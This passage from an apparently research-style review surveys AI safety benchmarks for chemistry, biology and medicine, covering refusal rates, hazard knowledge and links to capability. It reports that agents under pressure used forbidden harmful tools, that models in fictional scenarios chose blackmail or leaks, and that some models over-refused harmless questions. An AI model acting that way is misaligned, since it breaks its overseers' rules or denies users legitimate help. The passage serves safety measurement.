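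Filtering also changes the results on severity. Jin and colleagues calculated "expected harm" by multiplying the severity of a model's answers by the share of questions it answered. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the most severe answers but withheld answers to 18% of the questions, so its expected harm was 63.9, compared with 69.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered everything. Most of the withheld answers were empty replies. Without the filter, Claude Opus 4.8 would score 77.2 if the withheld answers were as severe as the others.

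Across all 12 models, knowledge and resistance had a rank correlation of 0.56. The 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.88, and a separate significance test gave a *p*-value of 0.06, so this is at most a hint that the more knowledgeable models resisted better. The 2024 results were weak and negative. An important difference between the two samples is that the example models Ren and colleagues list all have downloadable weights, while Jin and colleagues tested commercial services with whatever filters the companies had added.

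The knowledge results were similar in a small cybersecurity trial. Three models each answered more than 98% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their resistance scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. Knowledge scores this close to the maximum could not explain that difference, and the test was probably too easy to measure what separates the models.

### Can a model judge these answers?

Jin and colleagues checked the judge against three experts in chemical and biological safety, who scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the model names or the judge's scores. The experts agreed closely with one another. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the severity of the answers.

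The judge's absolute scores were too high by an average of 23.8 points for resistance and 18.4 for severity. On resistance, it scored conversations 40 points higher than the experts did when it called them unsafe, compared with 17 points higher when it called them safe. A weak defender may therefore be considerably weaker than its score suggests.

Five other models graded some of the results to check whether GPT-4o-mini scored other GPT models more leniently. It scored the severity of answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for the other families. A higher severity score is worse, so this made GPT models look more dangerous. The ranking of models by resistance barely depended on the judge. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini and the average of the other judges was 0.988 for resistance and 0.776 for severity.

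The evidence reasonably supports the finding that severity did not fall, but it would be much weaker support for a claim that severity rose. All 12 models' scores lie within 8.6 points of one another, or 4.6 points when converted to the experts' scale. Many of the questions were also dual-use requests that even the most resistant models usually answered, so a higher severity score may partly reflect a newer model giving more complete answers to legitimate laboratory questions.

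### Agents under pressure

Besides deciding whether to refuse a user, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may have to choose between a safe method and a harmful one. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice in 5,874 simulated workplace tasks covering biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which includes an agent's attempts to copy itself or gain resources.

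Each task had a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful tool. The instructions stated that both would finish the job and described the damage the harmful one would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue. The researchers recorded whether the agent ever used the harmful tool.

Without pressure, the 12 models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of tasks on average. Under pressure, the average was 46.9%, and rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models knew they were not allowed to use the tool, since they said so in more than 99% of cases when asked.

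Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena score, their measure of capability. The chart's caption links higher capability with more harmful choices, while the main text links it with more safety. In either direction, a correlation this small accounts for only about 1% of the variation in safety.

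The data fit the paper's conclusion that capability and safe choices are largely unrelated, but 12 models are too few to establish it. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.50 to +0.64, so the relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of capability. In the 2024 comparison, scores from the same site correlated with the capability score at only 62.1%.

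Individual pairs of models do not suggest a consistent pattern either. The larger Llama 3.1 model used the harmful tool less often than the smaller one (55.4% versus 66.5%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% versus 68.0%).

Wording had a larger effect than either of these differences in size. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its function and the warning unchanged, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This fits the idea that safety training teaches models to react to words that signal danger. Rates also varied by subject, which an average across fields would hide. With the original names, o3-mini used the harmful tool in 12.9% of biology tasks, 27.7% of chemistry tasks and 51.1% of cybersecurity tasks, and the order was the same for models from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

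### How small samples mislead

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks of agent safety to see whether they ranked models in the same order. Two of the four were R-Judge and AgentHarm. On R-Judge, a model judges whether a recorded agent session is safe, while AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the share of harmless sessions that a model recognised on R-Judge had a rank correlation of only +0.02 with safety on AgentHarm. In the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which wrongly suggested that models that were good at one were bad at the other.

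To see how easily this could happen, the researchers repeatedly picked seven of the 18 models at random. A quarter of these samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even all 18 models were too few to settle the question, because the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

Several other correlations in the audit changed as the sample grew:

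| Comparison | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless sessions and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| MMLU score and recognising harmless sessions | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resistance to attack prompts | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

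The third row covers misalignment, which here means pursuing a goal by harmful means the user did not ask for. In fictional scenarios, each model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, but this link was weaker in the larger panel. The 95% intervals for the link in each panel and for the change between them all include zero. The data therefore do not show that more capable models behave worse, or that newer models differ from the earlier ones in this respect.

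The last row matters for the claim that safe behaviour does not rise automatically. Ren and colleagues found weak negative links between capability and resistance to attack in 2024. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive link on their larger panel (interval +0.03 to +0.60), and Jin and colleagues also found a positive one. Newer capable models may resist attacks better because their developers have put more work into resistance, but the studies also used different attacks and models. Across these studies, the link between capability and resistance is not stable, unlike the consistently strong link between capability and hazard knowledge.

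### A score that rewards always answering "unsafe"

A correlation is only as good as the scores that go into it. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe sessions that it catches. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of the 571 sessions in R-Judge, 52.7% are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some extent. This can happen because F1, like a refusal test without harmless requests, gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless session.

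Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe sessions a model labels unsafe and the share of harmless sessions it labels harmless. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The choice of score also affects how closely safety judgement on R-Judge appears to follow general capability. Across 20 models, scores calculated from the same answers had correlations with MMLU of +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for the share of harmless sessions recognised as harmless.

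### Adjusting for capability

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. In the 18-model comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the safest AgentHarm score, 0.89. It was also one of the weakest models on GPQA and judged only 4% of the harmless sessions on R-Judge safe. Its AgentHarm score may reflect inability as much as refusal.

Adjusting for capability is a way to separate the two. Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised results on MMLU and GPQA to make a capability score. To compare two other measures, they then took four steps:

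1. Rank the models on capability and on both measures.
2. Use a model's capability rank to predict its rank on each measure.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual rank, which leaves a residual.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

A positive correlation means that models which do better than expected for their capability on one measure also tend to do so on the other. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated at +0.72 with resistance to attack prompts across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement, though encouraging, does not show that either one measures safety in general. None of the three safety benchmarks with enough data had a detectable link to success at ordinary customer-service tasks after the same adjustment, but with so few models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate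 link.

The adjustment accounts only for capability that the score measures. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions, so two models with equal scores could still differ greatly in their ability to use tools. Some of what remains after the adjustment may be capability that these tests don't measure.

Whether to adjust scores for general capability depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher testing whether safety training worked should not treat a model as safer because it is unable to finish a task. A company deciding whether to release that model has reason to count the inability, because an agent that cannot complete an attack is less dangerous for now. The company has even less reason to adjust hazard knowledge for capability, since that would remove most of the increase it is worried about.

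### Cause, shared developers and real harm

Even a strong correlation cannot show that greater capability causes greater hazard. More training compute could raise both, as the 2024 figures suggest, and so could training on more scientific text. Nor can a correlation show that greater capability causes greater resistance. GPT models became more knowledgeable and much more resistant between 2023 and 2026, but a company that improves its models usually revises its safety training and filters too, and comparing the finished products cannot separate the effects of these changes.

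Models from one developer are also not independent evidence. They often share training data, safety policies and filters, so researchers may learn little more from ten models made by two companies than from two models. Jin and colleagues' 12 models came from only four developers, and the three with the most empty replies were all versions of Claude Opus.

Within individual developers, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and resistance to attack prompts was +0.67 among five Anthropic models and +0.64 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.40 among four models each from Meta, Google and Mistral. Four models are far too few to establish a company's true pattern. Differences between developers were clearer, even at similar levels of capability. For example, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Developers' choices may account for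 differences of this size, but the comparison does not show which choices matter.

Rank correlations also don't measure the amount of harm. If every model's score on a hazard test fell by half, the order and the correlation would stay the same. A group of harmless models could therefore have the same ranking as a group of dangerous ones. None of these comparisons measured whether someone acted on a model's errors by relying on a bad medical answer or installing insecure code.

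## Refusal tests in chemistry, biology and other sciences

Chemistry and biology now have several refusal tests of their own, which can expose weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. These tests use different requests, graders and scoring rules, so the same model can look safe on one and unsafe on another.

### How SoSBench builds technical requests

SoSBench has 3,000 harmful prompts, 500 each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues took its hazardous terms from official documents, including United Nations rules and a fire-protection standard. In chemistry, they kept only materials with the highest rating for both flammability and instability. The chemistry prompts therefore concentrate on explosives, and a good score on them is only weak evidence that a model would refuse harmful requests about poisons.

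The researchers put these terms and their expert equivalents into request templates. They took some templates from AdvBench, a general refusal test, and wrote the others themselves. GPT-4o-mini then reworded the requests for variety but kept the technical terms.

Three small open models then answered each request, and another model checked the answers. Jiang and colleagues excluded requests that none of the three answered harmfully, reasoning that stronger models would probably refuse them too or lack the knowledge to answer. This filter favours requests that get past weak safeguards, so harmful-answer rates on SoSBench are probably higher than for a random sample of harmful requests. The filter should affect the ranking of models less than it affects these rates.

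GPT-5 judged whether each response, including any reasoning the tested model showed, broke a detailed content policy. The table gives the share of responses that broke the policy for eight of the 26 general-purpose models, and the average for all 26.

| Model | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Pharmacology | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 15.8% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
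| Claude Opus 4.1, without reasoning | 12.8% | 14.6% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 10.8% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.8% | 28.8% | 42.6% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 37.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| Grok 3 | 63.8% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 95.4% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 84.9% |
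| Average of 26 models | 41.7% | 45.7% | 55.5% | 68.4% | 50.2% |

Chemistry had the lowest average of the six fields and pharmacology the highest. All but one of the 26 models did worse in pharmacology than in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier safety tests covered some fields less well, which fits the argument about a shortage of examples. Everyday safety tests often include explosives, so models may have had more practice at refusing the chemistry prompts. But the requests also differ between fields, and the pharmacology ones may be harder to recognise as harmful.

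GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to almost none of the requests in AdvBench, a general refusal test, but to half of those in SoSBench. Technical language may explain part of this gap, and the filter explains part of it too. A different model, LlamaGuard, judged the AdvBench answers. AdvBench also dates from 2023, so developers have had time to train against it. Separating these causes would require testing the same requests in plain and technical wording, with one judge for both.

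Larger models were not consistently safer. In one family of reasoning models, the harmful-answer rate fell from 94.8% for the smallest to 87.8% for the largest. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate stayed roughly flat and rose slightly at the largest size. Jiang and colleagues found that only a few of the safe answers came from a lack of scientific knowledge.

Six models with specialist scientific training gave harmful answers to between 59.3% and 91.5% of the requests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that further training on specialist text can weaken the effects of earlier safety training, but testing this would require comparing the specialist models with the models they were built from.

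### Uneven refusal outside science

Two tests suggest that models refuse ordinary harms unevenly, so specialised science may not be their only weak spot. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, gave five open models 140 scenarios in seven areas and asked for help committing the harm. Averaged over the five models, compliance ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for designing surveillance systems, a gap of 71 percentage points. The gap could be wider for individual models, such as Gemma 3, whose rates in the same two areas were 8% and 93%.

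Bugaud chose the areas partly for how clearly the law forbids each harm, so they are not a random sample. Compliance was lowest in areas with dedicated criminal laws. Models may have learned from text about those laws, criminal requests may contain more obvious warning words, or there may be other reasons, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Five commercial models complied far less often, with no rate above 40.4% in any area, but they too complied most often in scientific fraud and surveillance. Bugaud tested them through a coding product with its own filters.

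In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) found an almost identical gap, but between different areas. The average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Each area had only 25 prompts, and Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing tool. He also wrote the policies, so a low score may partly mean that developers set different limits for their models.

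On SoSBench, the averages for chemistry and pharmacology differ by 27 points. The tests are too different to compare these gaps directly, but a large gap clearly does not require technical difficulty, since recognising a plan to spy on dissidents takes no scientific training. Uneven coverage in safety training, or uneven policies, could explain the weak spots both inside and outside science.

### Knowledge and refusal in the same models

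Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured hazard knowledge and refusal in 18 models. It tested three of them both with and without reasoning, giving 21 sets of results. All 21 scored between 53.2% and 79.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, above the expert baseline of 43.3%. The baseline comes from only two experts working without reference material on a test that covers every stage of an attack, so beating it shows broad recall more than practical skill.

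Refusal rates varied much more than knowledge scores. In biology, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4% on WMDP and refused 12.8% of the SoSBench requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.0% and refused 87.7%. Jin and colleagues found a similar difference in refusal between two equally knowledgeable models. The Lab concludes that hazardous knowledge and refusal in biology "may be independent".

Its numbers only partly support this. The rank correlation between the Lab's average of two knowledge tests and its average of two refusal tests is about +0.16 (95% interval roughly −0.29 to +0.56). But the correlation between WMDP biology and SoSBench biology alone is about +0.48 (+0.06 to +0.76), so models that knew more on that pair of tests also tended to refuse more. For the equivalent chemistry tests, the correlation is +0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. None of these results suggests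 that knowledge makes models refuse less.

The Lab also proposed an early-warning threshold for chemistry, based on the average of five scores. Three reward wrong answers on knowledge tests and two reward refusals. An average below 51.3% triggers the warning. A model that knew everything and refused every harmful request would average 40% and trigger it, while one that got every knowledge question wrong and tried to help with every harmful request would average 60% and pass. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights might accept this, because users can remove refusal but cannot easily add knowledge. For a chatbot behind a company's filters, the average obscures the most important distinction, which is between what the model knows and what it will help with.

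Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026 update) covers five risk areas but leaves out biology and chemistry.

### Are the chemical requests all harmful?

Besides SoSBench, the Lab used 454 chemical questions from SciKnowEval, a larger benchmark, that it describes as harmful. Five of the 21 sets of results had refusal rates below 4%. The table gives those five and three others for comparison.

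| Model | WMDP chemistry, correct | SciKnowEval chemistry, refused | SoSBench chemistry, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.5% | 1.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.8% | 2.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 67.2% | 3.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 69.6% | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4% | 4.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 75.3% | 29.5% | 93.9% |
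| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 92.7% | 81.3% |

The Lab calls the low rates critical failures, but it is odd for a model to refuse half of one set of harmful chemistry requests and almost none of another. The chemical set is the outlier, since the same five models refused between 35.7% and 59.6% of SciKnowEval's harmful biology questions. Many questions in the chemical set may be ordinary or dual-use chemistry that a model has good reason to answer. If so, Llama 3.1 8B's 92.7% refusal rate, which the Lab presents as the only appropriate result, would be a sign of over-refusal.

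*SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assembled 70,203 questions from papers, textbooks, databases and older tests. Language models did much of the writing and checking, and two experts reviewed about 5% of the newly generated questions for quality. This is a reasonable way to build a large science exam, but it does not establish that each "harmful" item would help someone do harm.

It is also possible that all the items are harmful and that the models answer them because of their plain academic wording. A panel of chemists could settle this by labelling each question as harmful or not without seeing any answers.

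The doubt affects one of the Lab's main conclusions, that safeguards are weaker in chemistry than in biology. On SoSBench, the reverse was true in 18 of the 21 sets of results.

### How much would the answer help?

*SciHazard* argues that refusal rates misjudge scientific harm, because they ignore how usable an answer is, and that general-purpose models make poor judges of it. The benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones in 12 disciplines, including law and economics. It scores each reply as

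harm = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8.

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 for an answer. *E* measures how easily someone could carry out the answer, and *N* measures how much the answer adds to what is already public, each from 1 to 4. An answer to a question of severity 4 with *E* = 3 and *N* = 1 scores 4 × 1 × (3 + 1)/8 = 2. To estimate *E*, a model writes a ten-item checklist of what a working answer would need and checks the answer against it. To estimate *N*, the model searches the web and specialist databases for the answer's main claims.

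Experts also find overall harm hard to judge. Three doctoral candidates spent an average of about an hour and a half on each of 173 cases, but their agreement on a single overall rating was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.83 when they rated the two components separately and the formula combined the ratings.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.15 when it simply judged harm and 0.77 when it followed the *SciHazard* method. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the experts' combined score uses the same formula. The improvement on *E* alone, from 0.55 to 0.76, is smaller but more convincing.

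In another experiment, the researchers changed key values so that a procedure would no longer work. The *SciHazard* score fell by 27%, but the simple judges' direct ratings of harm hardly changed. Scores from StrongReject, an older method, fell by 54% when the researchers added safety warnings and left the harmful content alone.

The table shows how far refusal and harm can diverge. Harm per answer leaves out refusals, and harm per request counts them as 0.

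| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Harm per answer | Harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.42 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.95 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% | 2.90 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 1.44 |

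OpenAI's o3 refused most often, but the answers it gave were among the most harmful. *SciHazard* concludes that high refusal rates do not imply safety. That is right about the individual answers, but o3 still had the lowest harm per request of the 19 standard models, and much of that was due to its refusals. Each model also refused a different set of questions, so the harm-per-answer figures compare models on different questions.

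Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. By design, the harmless questions reuse dangerous-sounding words from the hazardous ones but ask about detection, defence or emergency response. This is consistent with models reacting more to such words than to a question's purpose.

Turning a model into a research agent that searches the web often weakened refusal. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of hazardous questions as a chatbot but only 12.1% inside one agent system. However, a Qwen model in another system produced less harm than it did alone, and it also refused 88.3% of the harmless questions.

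### How a molecule is written

Refusal can also depend on details unrelated to danger. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make 282 molecules, ranging from harmless compounds to banned drugs and chemical weapons. They identified each molecule in up to four ways: by its common name, a registry number and two text codes for its structure. The three work for onepot AI, a chemistry company that uses language models in its own laboratory and so has a practical interest in models that answer harmless questions.

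At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for hazardous targets varied from 81% to 90% depending only on the chemical notation used, and Claude Haiku 4.5's varied from 1% to 17%. No single notation produced the most refusals for every kind of substance. A chemist would recognise the same molecule in every notation, so a refusal based on understanding the risk should not depend on which one is used.

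More reasoning did not have a consistent effect either. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.5's refusal rate by about 14 points and Claude Opus 5's by about 11, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 7. On SoSBench, longer reasoning slightly reduced harmful answers from models that hide their reasoning and increased them in models that show it. Visible reasoning counts as part of the response, so a model can break the policy in its reasoning even if it then refuses.

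To penalise both kinds of mistake, Wang and colleagues at onepot AI combine two rates in an index,

*A* = √(*c* × *q*),

where *c* is the share of harmless targets that a model helps with and *q* is the share of hazardous targets that it refuses. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, refused nearly everything, including about 95% of the harmless targets, and scored only about 23%. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with nearly everything and scored close to zero.

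GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on established hazards but 67% on 201 designer drugs, most of them less familiar relatives of controlled drugs. Claude Fable 5 fell only from 84% to 80%. The onepot team suggests that GPT-5.5 may recognise known molecules without assessing the risk of new ones. Part of GPT-5.5's drop could also reflect policy, because some of the 201 drugs are enhancement products that the law does not control.

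The refusal rates leave out replies that reveal some relevant chemistry before the model refuses or a filter cuts it off. GPT-5.6 Sol gave such replies for about 22% of hazardous targets at high effort, so counting its final refusals as safe would overstate how much it withheld. But even a full answer might not work in a laboratory. On a separate test of judging whether real reactions had succeeded, a simple statistical model beat every language model for seven of eight reaction types.

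### Refusing too much and too little in biology

BioTIER measures over-refusal and under-refusal side by side. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, recruited 15 specialists to write 542 prompts in three risk tiers:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 prompts) covers the narrow topics with the highest risk, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern* (149 prompts) covers research with notable potential for misuse. Verified scientists should have access, but general users should not.
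- *Related Biology* (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including many that come close to the boundary.

The refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers that a model declines, and the permit score is the share of Related Biology prompts it answers. Three models vote on whether each reply contains the content the user asked for. They don't judge whether that content is accurate or usable. This makes the vote easier but leaves open whether the reply could cause harm, which *SciHazard* tries to answer.

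Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER, has since tested newer models, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports changes over several weeks. Arrows in the table show these and earlier repeat tests.

| Model | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October → 5 November 2026 | about 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |
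| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October → early November 2026 | 88.5% → about 80% | about 97–99% |
| GPT-5.5, May → July 2026 | 67.2% → 52.3% | nearly unchanged, near 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May → July 2026 | 45.5% → 73.5% | nearly unchanged, near 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | near 100% |

The models that refused the most high-risk requests also refused the most harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were close to the boundary with high-risk ones, so their permit scores overstate how often a typical biology student would be refused. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose by 28 points with almost no drop in how many harmless requests it answered.

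The two scores don't give a single ranking of the models. On onepot's index, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the July version of Gemini 3.1 Pro would both score about 85%, but Sonnet wrongly refuses about a quarter of the harmless prompts, and Gemini answers about a quarter of the high-risk ones. A teacher would probably prefer Gemini's mistakes, while a biosecurity official would prefer Sonnet's.

A model's rank also depends on which other models are included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam a refuse score of 64.6%, second among 13 models. In Marshall and colleagues' larger group, more than a dozen models scored higher than Beam.

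Newer, more capable models often behaved more safely, but mainly where developers had made safety a priority. Refuse scores rose from 11–26% in OpenAI's GPT-4 series to roughly 47–73% in its GPT-5 series. Anthropic's large Opus 4.8 scored about 95% and its small Haiku 4.5 only 41.1%, a gap that Marshall and colleagues attribute to a company policy of putting the strongest protections on the most capable models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were also recent and capable, yet both scored below 30%.

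Even the four best models were weak on the same high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. It accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk prompts that these models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A model can therefore have an overall refuse score of 95% and still provide very little protection on a particular topic.

A strict model also offers limited protection while permissive ones remain available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, and five more models raised the total only to 388. The test does not show how many of those answers were correct or would help an attacker.

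### Scores that change after release

The repeated tests used the same prompts, so the differences in the table suggest that the services changed. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model's own replies, but in July almost all of them came from blocks outside the model. SecureBio also attributes the later changes in Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to such system-level safeguards. Anthropic says in its documentation for a later model that it is still working to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

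Within a week, Claude Opus 5.5 was answering about 50% more harmless prompts, while its refuse score barely changed. At least some of its earlier over-refusal was therefore not needed to block the high-risk prompts in this test. This does not imply that the underlying model learned anything about biology or harm in that week. A refusal score for a commercial service needs a date, because a score from before release may no longer describe the service people use.

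## Safety tests in healthcare

Most safety tests in chemistry and biology measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. Healthcare has such tests too, but it also has tests of whether a model's mistakes could cause harm, and greater medical knowledge should reduce that harm.

### One rise in knowledge, two tests

Suppose an old model gets 80% of medical facts right and its successor gets 95%. Each model answers 1,000 ordinary questions and refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose also that a harmful answer works only if its facts are right.

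| Invented result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered wrongly | 200 | 50 |
| Harmful requests refused | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful answers that would work | 80 | 95 |

An error test would show three-quarters fewer wrong answers. A refusal test would show no change, although the new model gave 95 harmful answers that would work, up from 80. To return to 80, the new model would have to refuse about 91.6% of harmful requests.

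The example assumes that the new knowledge covers ordinary and harmful questions equally and that it doesn't help the model recognise harmful requests. Both assumptions may be false for real models.

### Errors in specialist consultations

NOHARM tests for harm caused by a model's errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases the test on 100 real cases from Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties. The researchers altered details that could identify a patient, then listed 4,249 actions that a model might recommend, such as tests, medicines and referrals. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

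Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. A rating of 1 or 9 means that the error could cause severe harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it could.

In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with medicines to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

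The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The mid-2026 version tested 20 models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

| Result | December 2025 version | Mid-2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential severe harm, best to worst model | 8.7–22.2% | 2.9–24.6% |
| Cases with potential severe harm if the doctor does nothing | 28.6% | 37% |
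| Share of severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | over 80% |

The best result improved greatly, but some of the improvement may not come from better models. The harm rate for doing nothing also changed between the two versions, even though that advice is the same in both, so the scoring probably changed.

In both versions, every model put fewer cases at risk of severe harm than doing nothing would. In the first version, however, the weakest models made more severe errors in total, about 40 across the 100 cases compared with 29 for doing nothing, but these were concentrated in fewer cases.

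All these figures describe potential harm if a doctor treated the model's advice as complete and followed it. They are not rates of injury to patients.

### When caution causes harm

Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. The benchmark partly explains this, since in its first version even random recommendations produced severe errors that were 63.9% omissions. The automatic grader also often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. But omissions made up a larger share of severe errors for models than for random recommendations, and the best models did better mainly because they left out fewer necessary tests and follow-up steps.

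Refusing to answer cannot prevent harm from errors of omission and may cause it. Wu and colleagues measured "restraint", or how much a model avoids recommending actions of uncertain value. In the first version, o3-mini had the highest restraint score but covered all the important actions in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Across 176 single models and teams of models, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint.

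Caution about risky behaviour may have a similar effect. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omission harm from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. Some of its scenarios concern harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous for someone who is likely to do it anyway. In one of these, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while five other models scored 1 or 2. Across nine harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.8 and Claude Opus about 0.7.

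GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.7 across ten scenarios in another group, "Golden Hour", so a general lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain its harm-reduction scores. Excessive caution is a more plausible explanation, though many of the individual scores come from a single response.

### Does capability make medical advice safer?

In the first version of NOHARM, more capable models tended to give safer advice. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on the science exam GPQA-Diamond and 0.64 with LMArena scores. Harm from errors therefore tended to fall as capability rose, rather than rising with it. But each benchmark accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety, so a developer could not use either in place of a safety test.

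The link is also weaker than the one between capability and hazard knowledge. The rank correlations here were 0.66 and 0.63, lower than those Ren and colleagues found for WMDP. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures of capability.

MedQA, the medical exam that Ren and colleagues counted towards general capability, had no significant correlation with safety in NOHARM. Many models now score close to the maximum on such exams, so their scores vary too little to predict much. Exam questions also list the possible answers, whereas a doctor asking for advice needs the model to think of a missing test without being given options.

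A safer model can improve care only if it influences what doctors do. In the later version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with access to GPT-5.4 for two of them. Access improved the plans, but many physicians made little use of the model. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, so combining the physicians' plans with everything the model suggested would have produced higher scores than either alone.

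### Conversations with patients

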